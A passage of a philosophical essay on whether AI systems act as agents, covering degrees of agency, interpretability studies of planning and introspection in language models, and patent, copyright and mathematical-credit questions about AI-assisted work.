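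On List's account, an agent must represent how things are and how it wants them to be, and must in some way evaluate its options. It therefore represents the outcome, and also represents the act if it considers an option as a way to reach its goal. It need not reflect on its reasons, since List allows the evaluation to be fast and instinctive. He also cites an argument by Benjamin Levinstein and Daniel Herrmann that bears on Hattiangadi and Schoubye's second premise. Accurate beliefs about the world would be very useful for predicting text, as they are for playing a board game or planning a journey, so a model that learns only to predict tokens could acquire such beliefs. Whether it has is largely an empirical matter.

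### Agency by degrees

Dung, in *Understanding Artificial Agency*, gives up the search for a single test. He describes agency by five dimensions, so that one system can score higher than another on some and lower on others:

| Dimension | What it measures | Examples of a minimal degree |
|---|---|---|
| Goal-directedness | Seeking some states and avoiding others | All living things; a chess program |
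| Autonomy | Starting its own activity, and relying on what it has learned | All animals; a game-playing program trained by reward |
| Efficacy | Affecting the world without help | All animals; some robots |
| Planning | Taking steps now for the sake of later ones | Scrub jays; programs trained by reward |
| Intentionality | Acting for reasons | Humans; perhaps intelligent animals |

A chatbot that only answers questions scores low on autonomy, because it does nothing until someone writes to it. It also has no efficacy, because a person must act on what it writes. List is less troubled by this and compares such a system to a hibernating animal, whose agency is only dormant. Dung's dimensions also apply to people. Someone with locked-in syndrome, who can move only her eyes, may plan and reason as well as anyone, but she has little efficacy.

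The dimensions involve different senses of conceiving. A system can be minimally goal-directed without representing any outcome, as a bacterium probably is. To be highly goal-directed, it must compare the values of outcomes and know which actions lead to them, as the rats did in the devaluation experiments, so it must represent both the outcome and the act. Intentionality is usually taken to require representing the reason. Dung thinks that a system acts for reasons if it has beliefs and can reflect on its reasons, approving or rejecting them. He therefore disagrees with Butlin, who thinks a program has reasons if it looks ahead. Dung counts looking ahead as a form of goal-directedness instead, but he leaves open whether a system could have reasons of its own without reflecting on them.

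Much of the disagreement between List and Dung about chess programs is over words. Both accept that a simple chess program searches for good moves, but List sees no need to call it an agent, while Dung calls it an agent with a low score. Scoring systems on dimensions cannot settle every dispute, because people can still disagree about the score. For example, even people who agree on what to call a language model may disagree about whether it reflects on its reasons when it writes out its reasoning or only produces text resembling reflection.

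### Life and function

Other writers hold that none of these scores matters unless the system is alive, or at least maintains itself as living things do. Barandiaran, Di Paolo and Rohde require an agent to keep itself in existence as something distinct from its surroundings. List mentions Keith Farnsworth's view that the main obstacle to free will in present-day robots is that none of them is a "Kantian whole". An animal is such a whole because its parts exist through and for the sake of one another. Its heart supplies its lungs with blood and its lungs supply its heart with oxygen, whereas a robot's wheels do not help to make its battery.

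Views like these exclude ordinary machines, however capable, because the criterion is how a thing exists rather than what it can do. A robot might fly an airliner, divert when fog closed the runway, and explain its decision, but none of this would help to rebuild its own parts. A bacterium qualifies as an agent although it has none of the robot's abilities, and it does not have to represent an outcome, an act or a reason.

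Functional accounts classify a system's internal states by what they do. A state can direct behaviour towards a target, and change when circumstances change, whether it is in neurons or in silicon. Chai and Railton list seven capacities, including representing the environment, having goals, making decisions and learning from results, and say an agent can have each to a greater or lesser degree. They see little reason to deny some agency to a sponge larva, which swims towards light and finds a place on the reef to settle, or to a robot vacuum cleaner that learns the layout of a room and starts work when the floor is dusty.

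Dung argues that if only biological things could be agents, a machine that behaved and functioned exactly like a human being would not be an agent, which he finds implausible. Someone who thinks that agency requires life would accept this conclusion, and could say that the machine has nothing at stake, just as it makes no difference to a vacuum cleaner whether the floor is clean. This is a good reason to think that organisms have interests that vacuum cleaners lack. It is less clearly a reason to deny that a machine acts, because people often act intentionally when nothing that matters to their survival is at stake, as when they hum a tune.

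Being alive is also not enough for acting. Baker mentions rats with implanted electrodes that let an experimenter direct their movements. Such a rat eats, breathes and repairs its tissues, but if a signal simply turned its body to the left, the turn would not be its own doing. The requirement may also not exclude machines forever, because the idea of self-maintenance doesn't rule out a machine that makes and replaces its own parts.

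If both sides agreed about everything the flying robot could do, and that it could not maintain itself, their dispute over whether it was an agent would be mostly about what "agent" means. They would disagree about what machines can do if one side went further and claimed that only something with a life of its own to preserve could weigh fog against a timetable. Building a machine that weighed the two without having such a life would prove that claim false.

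## Evidence on whether language models represent what they are about to do

Researchers have begun to look inside language models for signs that the models represent what they are about to write. They change a model's internal activity and see what it does next, much as experimenters changed a food's value to a rat. This method does not rely on what the model writes about itself.

A language model could plan ahead even though it produces one token at a time and no step selects a whole sentence or line. The calculations at each token, which run through dozens of layers, leave behind internal activity that the model uses when it produces later tokens. So a word that will end a line could already be influencing the words before it.

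### A rhyme before its line

In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) looked for a plan of this kind in Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small model that their company, Anthropic, released in October 2024. They gave the model the first line of a couplet, "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", and the model completed it with "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". The researchers expected to find that the model improvised, writing word by word and choosing a rhyme only at the end of the line.

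A single unit in such a model usually responds to many unrelated things, which makes its activity hard to interpret. The researchers therefore trained a second network to imitate the model's calculations using 30 million "features", many of which respond to one recognisable thing, such as a word or a rhyming sound. They then traced which features had led to "rabbit". Some important ones were active at the line break, before the model had written any of the second line. The sound of "grab it" had activated features for "rabbit" and "habit", and these later made "rabbit" more likely as the last word.

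Since the second network only approximates the model, the researchers tested this account by changing activity in the model itself. When they suppressed "rabbit" and "habit" and activated "green", a feature from another poem, the last word changed, but only if they intervened at the line break. They also activated "rabbit" or "green" in a random sample of 25 poems, and the model ended its line with that word in 70 per cent of cases. In one poem, after a first line about moonlight, the model had written a line ending in "night". With "green" active, it wrote a line about a green meadow that made sense but no longer rhymed.

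These results are good evidence that the model represented an outcome and not just a topic. The activated word usually came last, whereas a topic could come up anywhere in a line. The "rabbit" feature alone could be marking a topic, since carrots suggest rabbits, but moonlight does not suggest green.

The planned word also affected the words leading up to it. The "rabbit" features helped to produce "like", which prepares for a comparison with a rabbit, and suppressing them led the model to a different wording that suited "habit". This comes closer to representing the act, but a learned link from "rabbit" to "like" could have the same effect without anything in the model representing "like" as a means. One could test this by preventing the model from using comparisons. If the same "rabbit" activity immediately led it to another construction ending in "rabbit", a fixed link would be a poor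 explanation.

The researchers found features for planned words in only about half of the poems they examined. Either their method missed some plans or the model does not always plan. They also say their tracing method gives satisfying insight into only about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and that they chose to present successful cases.

### Attempts to find the plan in other models

Hanna and Ameisen (2026) argue in *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* that being able to read a future word from a model's activity does not show that the model is planning. When a model counts 2, 4, 6, one could probably predict its later outputs from its activity, but counting requires no plan. They say that a model plans only if some internal state causes both the later word and the earlier words that prepare for it. The rhyming study, which Ameisen had worked on, met both conditions.

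The first experiments tested short plans in five Qwen-3 models with between 0.6 and 14 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts). One prompt was "Someone who handles financial records is". To continue with "an" rather than "a", a model has to take account of the word "accountant" before writing it. The largest model correctly wrote "an" in more than 80 per cent of the cases that called for it, while the two smallest always wrote "a". Removing the features for the planned word made "an" less likely, and strengthening them made "an" more likely where models had wrongly written "a".

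The larger models seem to represent an outcome at least one word ahead. One objection is that a model might treat "an accountant" as a single unit and so plan nothing. Hanna and Ameisen reply with a sentence in which four of five dogs leave. To write that there "is" one dog left, and not "are", the model has to work out the number first, and it is much less plausible that it stores "is 1" as a unit.

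They found much less planning in couplets. When they replaced the features for one rhyming sound with those for another at the end of the first line, the larger models produced the new rhyme about 40 per cent of the time. But the words leading up to it did no more to set up the new rhyme than the original words did. The models seem to begin most lines with little planning, and the required sound becomes important near the end. The largest model occasionally seemed to plan a short phrase, such as "in the night".

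In *Where's the Plan?*, Ma and Rui (2026) compared what one can read from a model's activity with what the model uses, across 14 models from three families. In the largest model of each family, a simple classifier could often predict the coming rhyme from activity at the line break. They then replaced that activity with activity from a nearly identical line that ended in, say, "fear" instead of "fright". Only Gemma-3-27B regularly switched to the new rhyme, doing so in 63 per cent of completions when they intervened at the most effective layer. The swap hardly affected the other 13, most of which relied on activity at the rhyming word itself.

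Size cannot be the whole explanation, because Llama-3.1-70B hardly responded despite having more than twice as many parameters as Gemma-3-27B. The estimate for Gemma is also rough, since it comes from only five pairs of prompts.

Maar, Paperno and colleagues (2026), in *What's the plan?*, used simpler interventions to change the rhyme, or the answer to a question, in many models. But according to Ma and Rui, they found that in most open models of up to 30 billion parameters, the effective place to intervene was the last word of the first line. Activity there may represent only the sound of a word the model has already read. A model that matches this sound when it reaches the end of its own line represents the kind of ending it needs, but not a particular ending.

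The most thorough study that failed to find a plan is *Planning or Improvisation?* (2026), in which Jacopin tested four open models with between 0.6 and 2.6 billion parameters. Jacopin activated a rhyming word at the line break and had the models write the next line, collecting 8,640 lines across all conditions. The effect was strong but brief. In one set of 720 lines, the activated word was the first word in 703, but the rhymes changed little. A typical line was "Around the beach he soon found out", where "around" was the activated word.

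Jacopin offers three explanations. Planning may appear only in larger models, the plan may take a form that the features do not capture, or the small models may improvise. An experiment with one of the models, Gemma 2 2B, makes the second explanation less likely. Jacopin replaced all the model's activity at the line break with its activity from a poem that differed only in the last word of the preceding line. This should have transferred any plan stored there, whatever its form. The rhyme changed in 11 of 1,260 lines, compared with 4 without the intervention, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The other two explanations are compatible, since small models could improvise while some larger ones plan.

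Jacopin also found that even random interventions tend to have most effect just before the model produces a word. So if an intervention works just before the word that changes, its location is weak evidence of a plan. Anthropic's result avoids this objection, because the line break came several words before "rabbit". But Jacopin points out that nobody outside Anthropic has checked the result in full, since both the model and the 30 million features are proprietary. The best test would be to replace all of Claude 3.5 Haiku's activity at the line break, as Jacopin did with the smaller model. If the new rhyme appeared and the words before it changed to suit it, the result would no longer depend on how Anthropic labelled its features.

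### Words put in a model's mouth

The rhyming experiments concern what a model does next. Lindsey (2025), in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, asked whether a model can distinguish what it meant to write from what somebody else wrote for it. Users of some models can write part of the model's answer themselves, which engineers call prefilling. The main experiment used Claude Opus 4.1:

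1. The model reads a sentence and receives an instruction to say what word comes to mind.
2. The experimenter fills in a random word, such as "bread", as its answer.
3. The experimenter asks whether the model meant to say that or whether it was an accident. It usually answers that it was an accident.
4. The experimenter repeats the procedure, but this time adds activity representing bread while the model is reading the sentence. The model is now less likely to disown the word, and may invent a reason why bread came to mind.

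Lindsey obtained the activity for "bread" by recording the model's activity just before it answered a request to talk about bread, then subtracting its average activity for other words. The experiment used 50 pairs of sentences and words. Planting the matching word reduced disowning more than planting an unrelated word did, but had no similar effect when done only after the answer. The effect was strongest in Opus 4.1 and Opus 4, and weaker in several other Claude models.

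The written conversation is the same whether or not the experimenter plants the word, so the model cannot be judging from the text alone. Mrs GP, by contrast, knew what her anarchic hand was doing only by watching it. The model seems to compare the word with a record of its earlier activity and to treat a mismatch as a mistake in what it said, much as the shopper who finds margarine in his basket does not conclude that his list was wrong. Of these experiments, this one comes closest to showing that a model represents an act as its own.

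However, the experimenter wrote "bread" in both cases, so the planted activity did not cause the answer, and the model is mistaken when it accepts the word as intended. The experiment is therefore evidence about how the model judges whether it meant a word. It does not show whether intentions normally produce the model's words, as Anscombe's practical knowledge would require.

The model may also be checking only whether "bread" was a likely word given its earlier activity. Lindsey suggests a mechanism of this kind as the simplest explanation, but regards a model's prediction of its own next word as a kind of intention, because the prediction determines what the model writes. This is reasonable for a word the model is about to produce, but a reader can find a word likely in somebody else's sentence without intending to say it. One could plant activity for "bread" in the model before another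 speaker in the conversation says the word, then ask the model whether that speaker meant to say it. If the planted activity changed this answer as much as it changes the model's answer about its own word, the model would be judging what fits the conversation, not what it had meant to do.

Another experiment could separate intending a word from having it in mind. Lindsey also told models to think about aquariums while copying an unrelated sentence, and found activity representing aquariums as they wrote. An experimenter could tell a model to think about aquariums without mentioning them, then fill in "aquariums" as its answer. If the model accepted the word as intended, having it in mind would be enough to produce that judgement. A model that disowned the word would be distinguishing what it was thinking about from what it meant to say.

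*From Simulation to Enaction* (Asvin G. and Lindsey, 2026) reports a similar effect for whole topics in Llama-3.1-70B. When a prompt asks the model to think of a food and explain why it is interesting, it keeps choosing the same few foods. A fixed habit would produce the same pattern even if the model had not chosen a food before it started writing. But when the experimenters began its answer with a different topic, the model's predictions of later words became less certain, which suggests that the opening conflicted with something it had already prepared.

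The experimenters then began the model's answer with words such as "Haggis is" and asked the model whether someone had prefilled it. In five subject areas, the model gave "prefilled" a probability of between 0.56 and 0.99. They then replaced the activity stored for the user's question with activity from a question that asked about haggis directly. This lowered the probability to below 0.01 in four areas and to 0.16 in the fifth. When the model had chosen a food freely, replacing the stored activity could also make it report a prefill that had never happened. The experimenters produced this error in all eight areas they tried.

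The model's verdict depends on stored activity, but that activity may not represent an intention. It came from a question that named haggis, so the model may have compared its answer with the question it seemed to have been asked. To rule this out, one could take the activity from a question that led the model to choose haggis without naming it, such as one that mentioned a Scottish supper. If the verdict still changed, the stored activity would more plausibly represent the model's own choice. Asvin G. and Lindsey note that their prompts were simple and that the models they tested were well behind the most capable ones.

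The wording of the question also affects detection. *Prefill Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that Claude Opus 4.5 detected prefilled text less often when asked only whether it had written every word than when asked a question that mentioned prefilling. If the model only consulted a record of what it had meant to write, the wording should matter less. But this does not show that the model has no such record, since a person may also look harder for a forgery after hearing that there might be one.

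### Noticing a planted thought

In a separate test, Lindsey told models that an experimenter might plant a thought and asked whether they detected one. At the best setting, Opus 4.1 detected and correctly named the thought about 20 per cent of the time. In 100 trials with no planted thought, it never reported one. When it did detect a planted thought, it reported this before writing the planted word, so it could not have inferred the thought from its own text.

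In *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, Lederman and Mahowald (2026) repeated the test with large open models. The models could detect that something unusual had happened even when they could not reliably identify the planted concept, and their guesses tended to be common, concrete words. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026) likewise traces the ability to a process that detects anomalies, and finds that models acquire it in the later stages of training, after they have learned to predict text.

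Detecting an anomaly requires much less than conceiving of an act, since a person can feel that something is wrong without knowing what she was about to do. But anomaly detection alone cannot explain why Opus 4.1 accepted "bread" as its own word, because planting an unrelated word did not have the same effect. The two abilities also depend most on different layers of the model, which suggests they work differently.

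### Models' accounts of how and why they acted

A model can represent what it is doing and still be wrong about how it does it. Lindsey and colleagues found that when Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59, some of its features compute an approximate sum of around 92, while others compute the last digit, 5. Together they give 95. When the researchers asked how it had reached the answer, the model described the school method of adding 6 and 9 and carrying the 1. The researchers suggest that it learned to explain addition by imitating human explanations, separately from how it learned to add.

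This is a clear failure of self-report, but weak evidence that the model does not know what it is doing. Few people could say how their brains retrieve the sum of 6 and 9, but they still know that they are adding. It would be more worrying if models were equally wrong about the reasons for their choices.

The studies that Lindsey reviews give mixed evidence on whether models can identify the reasons for their choices. Plunkett and colleagues trained GPT-4o and a smaller version of it to choose between options using randomly generated weights for the options' attributes. The models could then report those weights accurately without seeing any of their own choices. Because the weights were random, the models could not have copied the answers from human writing. But when Laine and colleagues gave models situations in which two rules applied equally well, the models predicted which rule they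 would follow only slightly better than chance.

Binder and colleagues found that models trained to predict their own behaviour did so more accurately than other models trained to predict the same behaviour, and inferred that a model has privileged access to itself. Song and colleagues explained such results differently. They found that models predict one another better the more similar they are, and a model is more similar to itself than to any other model. If they are right, a model can predict what it will do without drawing on whatever is about to cause the action.

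Plunkett's result is the best evidence here that a model can represent its reasons, but it concerns general tendencies rather than reasons for particular actions. A man may know he is cautious without knowing why he took an umbrella this morning. Representing a reason in the full sense also requires the ability to assess it, and a model could report that it gives great weight to price without being able to judge whether it should.

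A better test would change what drives a single choice. Researchers could train a model to choose flats mainly by price, suppress the influence of price inside the model for one decision, and then ask the model why it chose that flat. The model should stop citing price if it reports the actual cause of its choice, but should still cite price if it is only repeating a fact it learned about itself.

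## Who counts as the doer when a machine does the work

When a language model picks a flat for someone, at least three parties contribute to the result. The user wanted a flat, the developer trained the model, and the model produced the choice. Courts and regulators have had to settle similar questions about people and their machines, usually to assign credit or blame, and their answers vary with the purpose.

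### The pilot in command

Under the US federal regulation *Responsibility and authority of the pilot in command* (eCFR), that pilot is "directly responsible for, and is the final authority as to," the operation of the aircraft. The rule does not mention autopilots, but the pilot is responsible whether she, a co-pilot or a motor moved the controls.

The rule suits aviation because it gives the pilot power along with responsibility. In an emergency that requires immediate action, she may break the other flight rules as far as the emergency demands, though she must explain herself in writing if the head of the aviation authority asks. AOPA, an association of aircraft owners and pilots, compares her authority to that of ships' captains in the days of sail. Unlike an autopilot that only holds a heading, she can also treat fog at the airport as a reason to divert and can defend the decision afterwards.

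Ordinarily the rule agrees with Frankfurt's account of guidance, since a pilot who watches the instruments and is ready to take over is guiding the flight. The two can differ on a long flight, when the captain is asleep in a bunk and a relief pilot sits at the controls. The captain is still in command, but nobody would say that she levelled the wings after a gust. The rule identifies the person who must answer for the flight, and she need not have conceived of any particular manoeuvre.

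### Conception in patent law

Patent law makes conception the test of who counts as an inventor. The US Patent and Trademark Office's *Revised Inventorship Guidance for AI-Assisted Inventions* (November 2025) uses the courts' definition of an inventor as someone who has formed in her mind "a definite and permanent idea of the complete and operative invention". The idea must be a particular solution, not just a general goal or research plan. It must be clear enough that a person with ordinary skill could build the invention without extensive research, and the inventor must be able to describe it in detail.

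A person who builds or tests an invention is not necessarily its inventor. *Burroughs Wellcome v. Barr Laboratories* (1994), one of the decisions behind the guidance, concerned AZT, an old and unsuccessful cancer drug. Scientists at Burroughs Wellcome had the idea of using it against HIV, and scientists at the National Institutes of Health tested it on infected human cells. The court held that the company's scientists were the only inventors for most of the patents. Like Davidson's carbon copier, they had something definite in mind but did not know that they would succeed, and the court did not require them to know.

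This test requires a person to have in mind the particular thing that will bring about an outcome, not just the outcome itself. Someone who only longs for a cure has therefore invented nothing. Marx's architect would pass, because he has the whole building in his imagination. If Ingold is right about Chartres, nobody there would have met the test for the cathedral as a whole.

### *Thaler v. Vidal* and the current guidance

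Stephen Thaler built an AI system called DABUS and named it as the sole inventor of a light beacon and a drinks container. Jones Day's *Federal Circuit Affirms Patent Inventors Must Be Human, Not AI* (2022) describes the beacon as flashing in a new way to attract attention and the container as based on fractal geometry. According to JD Supra, Thaler maintained that he had contributed nothing to the conception of either.

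The Patent Office refused Thaler's applications, and the Federal Circuit, the appeals court for patent cases, upheld the refusal in *Thaler v. Vidal* (2022). The Patent Act calls an inventor an "individual", which the judges took to mean a human being. That decided the case, so they did not have to consider whether DABUS, Thaler's AI system, had conceived of anything. If DABUS alone devised the beacon, as Thaler claimed, the beacon had no inventor under US patent law.

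Since then the Office has changed how it treats people who invent with a machine's help. Its guidance of February 2024 borrowed a test for joint inventors, which requires, among other things, that each person's contribution be significant. The 2025 guidance withdraws that test where one person works with an AI system, because a machine is not a person and so cannot be a joint inventor. The examiner should ask only whether the person conceived the invention. The Office classes AI systems as tools, like laboratory equipment and research databases, even though they may supply ideas.

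Lawyers disagree about how much has changed. Garg and Chagoya Cortés (2026), in *USPTO Issues New Inventorship Guidance for AI-Assisted Inventions (November 2025)*, call the new guidance a significant policy shift. Rich and Borella (2025) point out that both versions of the guidance rest on the same court decisions, and think the new one mainly encourages examiners to grant more patents. As written, the new test looks harder to pass, because it requires a person to have the whole idea rather than contribute significantly to it. But the Office also presumes that the people named on an application are the real inventors, so an applicant who doesn't disclose the machine's role may never face the question that Thaler raised by disclosing it.

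Suppose a cyclist wants a rear lamp that brightens when a car comes up behind her, and asks a model to design one without a camera or radar. The model proposes a microphone, a filter that picks out the sound of tyres, and a circuit that brightens the lamp as the sound gets louder. Suppose also that nobody has thought of this design before. She builds the lamp and it works.

The better reading is that the cyclist did not invent the lamp, although one might argue that she conceived it once she could describe every part well enough for anyone with ordinary skill to build it. Before she read the answer, she had only a goal, and understanding an idea is not the same as forming it. If she had read the same design in a letter from a friend, the friend would be the inventor. The guidance takes a similar line on new varieties of plant, where the inventor must have helped to create the plant as well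 as recognising that it was unique. Since the model cannot be the inventor either, nobody could patent the lamp.

Her claim is stronger if she adds an idea of her own. For example, spray on a wet road might drown out the sound of the tyres, and she might think of a second microphone whose signal the circuit can subtract from the first. Inventors may use other people's ideas, so she would have a good claim to have conceived the improved lamp, even though most of its parts came from the model.

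### Copyright and prompts

Copyright protects the way someone expresses an idea but not the idea itself, so it tends to favour the maker over the person who thought of the result. If a woman asks a painter for a picture of her house at dusk, the painter is normally the author, however clearly she imagined the picture.

Thaler also tested this branch of the law by naming another of his machines as the author of an image. In *Thaler v. Perlmutter* (2025), a federal appeals court in Washington held that a work must initially have a human author to qualify for copyright. The judges relied on the wording of the Copyright Act, which bases a copyright's length on the author's life, lets the author's heirs inherit it, and defines joint works by what their authors intend.

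In January 2025 the US Copyright Office concluded that prompts, the instructions a user gives a model, do not alone give the user enough control to be the author of the output, at least with the systems then in general use. Its example was a prompt for a picture of a cat in a robe and glasses, smoking a pipe and reading the Sunday newspaper. The system filled in the cat's breed and pose, which the prompt did not specify, and added an unrequested human hand holding the newspaper. A user can still claim what she contributes, such as a drawing of hers that remains visible in the output, or changes she makes to the output.

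Jason Allen's *Théâtre D'opéra Spatial*, which won a prize at the Colorado State Fair in 2022, is a somewhat difficult case for this view. Allen said that he revised his prompts at least 624 times, but in 2023 the US Copyright Office refused to register the picture unless he gave up any claim to what the image generator had produced. Someone who rejects hundreds of pictures before accepting one presumably has a fairly definite idea of what he wants. The Office answers that repeating a prompt is like rolling dice again, and that recognising a good result does not make a person its author.

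That answer is reasonable if authorship requires control over the details, and it brings copyright law closer to Frankfurt's view than to Anscombe's. Allen had an outcome in mind and kept going until he got it, but he had little control over individual brushstrokes. The argument will weaken as image generators follow instructions more closely. A user who could specify and correct every fold of a robe would be guiding the picture much as a pilot guides an aircraft through its controls.

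These rules don't settle whether a machine acts. The courts were interpreting the words "individual" and "author", which the law can use in ways that have little to do with who did what. When an employee writes a manual as part of her job, American copyright law treats her employer as the author, even if the employer is a company whose directors never read the manual. Criminal law comes closer to the philosophical question, since a defendant who pleads automatism denies that he acted at all.

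### Two proofs and their signatures

Mathematicians have no patent office to settle who gets credit for a theorem, so they have had to describe for themselves what they and their machines did. On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, who works at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had found with the company's model Claude. The hypothesis, which dates from 1859, says that certain points called zeros all lie on one line, and it has consequences for how the prime numbers are distributed. Alpöge wrote, "I believe I have, working with Claude, discovered a proof".

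In his statement, Alpöge is unusually frank about what he and Claude each contributed. He had noticed that two different ideas could work together in a simplified problem, and he steered the project towards a real setting that resembled it. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic mathematician claims he and Claude proved Riemann Hypothesis* explains that he took his lead from Sergei Stepanov, who in 1969 proved a counterpart of the hypothesis in an easier area of mathematics. Stepanov's method used a tool from calculus that fails for whole numbers, and Alpöge replaced that tool with a chain of mathematical transformations. Claude suggested the length of the chain, which was √X for a sum over the whole numbers up to X. Alpöge expected this length to astonish other mathematicians.

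After that, he says, Claude "far outpaced me". He admits that he has little mastery of one of the main areas the proof draws on, and his description of the parts he knows least paraphrases a summary Claude wrote. His timeline of the discovery also came from Claude, after a search through the records. Anscombe's builder knows without observation that she is building a wall. Alpöge likewise knew without observation that he was looking for a proof along certain lines, but he learned much of what the proof contained by observation, as the detective learns what is in the shopper's basket.

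Alpöge released the proof as 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step, and Lean's community certified it the next day. Alex Kontorovich, a mathematician at Rutgers University, accepted the result but said he did not yet understand it, according to Associated Press' *Anthropic worker claims to have solved a Holy Grail of math problems*. The Clay Mathematics Institute, which offers a million dollars for a proof, had not decided whether to pay Alpöge. Its president told the BBC that the rules came from "a pre-AI era", according to International Business Times' *Claude-Assisted Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026).

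Nobody can patent a theorem, but the test for inventors is still a useful comparison. Alpöge had far more than a goal when the decisive steps came, since he had chosen the approach. But he did not have a settled idea of the complete proof, and when he announced the proof he could not yet have described it in detail. He would have a stronger claim as a joint inventor, if the law allowed the other inventor to be a machine.

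By contrast, the machine was credited with solving the invariant subspace problem. On 2 December 2026 Anthropic posted a five-page paper whose author line reads "Claude (Anthropic)". The problem is whether every operator of a certain kind, which moves the points of an infinite-dimensional space around, must keep some smaller region of the space within itself. The paper proves that the answer is no by constructing an operator with no such region. CafeF's *AI tuyên bố giải được bài toán bế tắc hàng chục năm* (2026) reports that the idea grew out of an OpenAI preprint on a weaker problem, which Claude read on 5 November, and that the proof existed by 14 November. Anthropic's researchers confirmed the argument and improved its presentation.

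People also had to check that the computer had verified the right statement. Lean can confirm that a proof establishes the claim at the top of a file, but not that this claim matches the invariant subspace problem. Go Check Yourself's *GCY's audit of the claimed counterexample to the invariant subspace problem* (2026) describes how an outside group unpacked the definitions, found that the claim matched the problem, and ran the proof through three separate checking programs.

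A signature is weak evidence of who did the work, because customs about who signs differ. In November 2026 the company Physical Superintelligence announced a proof of the Aaronson-Ambainis conjecture, about when quantum computers can far outperform ordinary ones. AI models produced the mathematical statements, the first draft of the paper and the Lean version. Yet Infobae's *Una startup dice que una IA inédita de Anthropic resolvió un problema* (2026) reports that the company names a person, David Turturean, as responsible for the paper's correctness. Turturean built the system that ran the model and reviewed the paper, so his position is rather like a pilot in command's.

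The mathematician Johannes Schmitt tried to be more exact by labelling every paragraph of a paper as written by a human or by AI and linking to the prompts. The Decoder's *GPT-5 allegedly solves open math problem without human help* objects that the labels leave out who wrote the prompts and who selected and corrected the answers. The objection is sound, because a model may write a paragraph that carries out a person's idea.

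### What the user, the developer and the model conceived

Alpöge brought an approach to his project, but a user may contribute much less. MDZ's *Una inteligencia artificial sorprende ante un gran desafío de las matemáticas* reports that in August 2026 an Anthropic employee with no specialist mathematical training asked Claude to solve the Riemann hypothesis, one of the most famous problems in mathematics. The model worked for 36 hours, tried 650 ideas without success, and divided the work among about 60 subagents. It proved that at least two thirds of the zeta function's nontrivial zeros lie on the critical line, up from the previous record of five twelfths, but it did not prove the hypothesis itself in that attempt.

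*More Than Two Thirds of the Zeros of the Riemann Zeta Function* (2026) names Claude as its author, and a note on the first page credits Claude with the argument and its verification. According to the note, the employee, Jarred Sumner, posed the problem and guided the investigation, and two mathematicians, Ralph Furman and Alpöge, take responsibility for communicating the result. Unless Sumner's guidance included mathematical ideas, he was in the same position as the cyclist who asked for a lamp, and he did not even get the result he had asked for.

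The developer's staff wanted a model that was good at mathematics and may well have hoped for results like these. But they could train a model to find proofs without having any particular proof in mind, just as a mathematician's teachers need not have thought of her theorems. Alpöge used the model and also worked for the developer, but he contributed his approach as a mathematician working on the problem.

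It is easier to blame developers for what a program does than to credit them for it. When a program that monitors mental health gives bad advice, Popa holds its designers and programmers responsible, and possibly also the medical professionals who thought it suitable for the patient. If the designers made the program overestimate the risk of self-harm when the signs are unclear, they are answerable for the resulting false alarms, even though they never had any particular patient in mind.

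Timaite and Castelle, in *Agents without Agency*, warn that talk of increasingly independent AI agents can help companies shift blame onto their models. They also argue that agency is something people attribute to one another when holding one another to account, not a property that a thing has. This describes the signatures on mathematical papers well. It is less convincing about action in general, because whether a swallow is flying or being carried by a gale does not depend on what anyone attributes to the bird.

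It is harder to say what the model conceived. Claude suggested a chain of length √X before much of the proof existed, and later work depended on that suggestion, so it served at least partly as a plan. Keshet would reply that the suggestion meant nothing to the model. Even if it did, the model may never have represented all 17 million lines in any single state. Claude may have been more like the masons at Chartres, who knew what they were doing with each stone, than like Marx's architect, who pictured the whole building before it was built.

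The Patent Office avoids this difficulty by calling every AI system a tool, but that does not settle who proved the theorem about two thirds of the zeros. When Davidson's officer fires a torpedo, he sinks the ship, because an agent does what his tools bring about. If Claude is such a tool, then Sumner proved the theorem, even though he may not have been able to follow the proof. Most mathematicians would find that absurd. If Claude is an agent, then Sumner did not prove the theorem by getting Claude to prove it, just as Jones did not shoot Clifford by getting Smith to shoot him.

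Someone who still thinks of Claude as a tool could say that proving, unlike sinking a ship, requires understanding, so Sumner proved nothing. Then it seems nobody proved the theorem, unless Furman and Alpöge did when they studied the argument and saw that it worked. Students who follow Euclid's proof that there are infinitely many primes also see that it works, but they don't get the credit for the proof.
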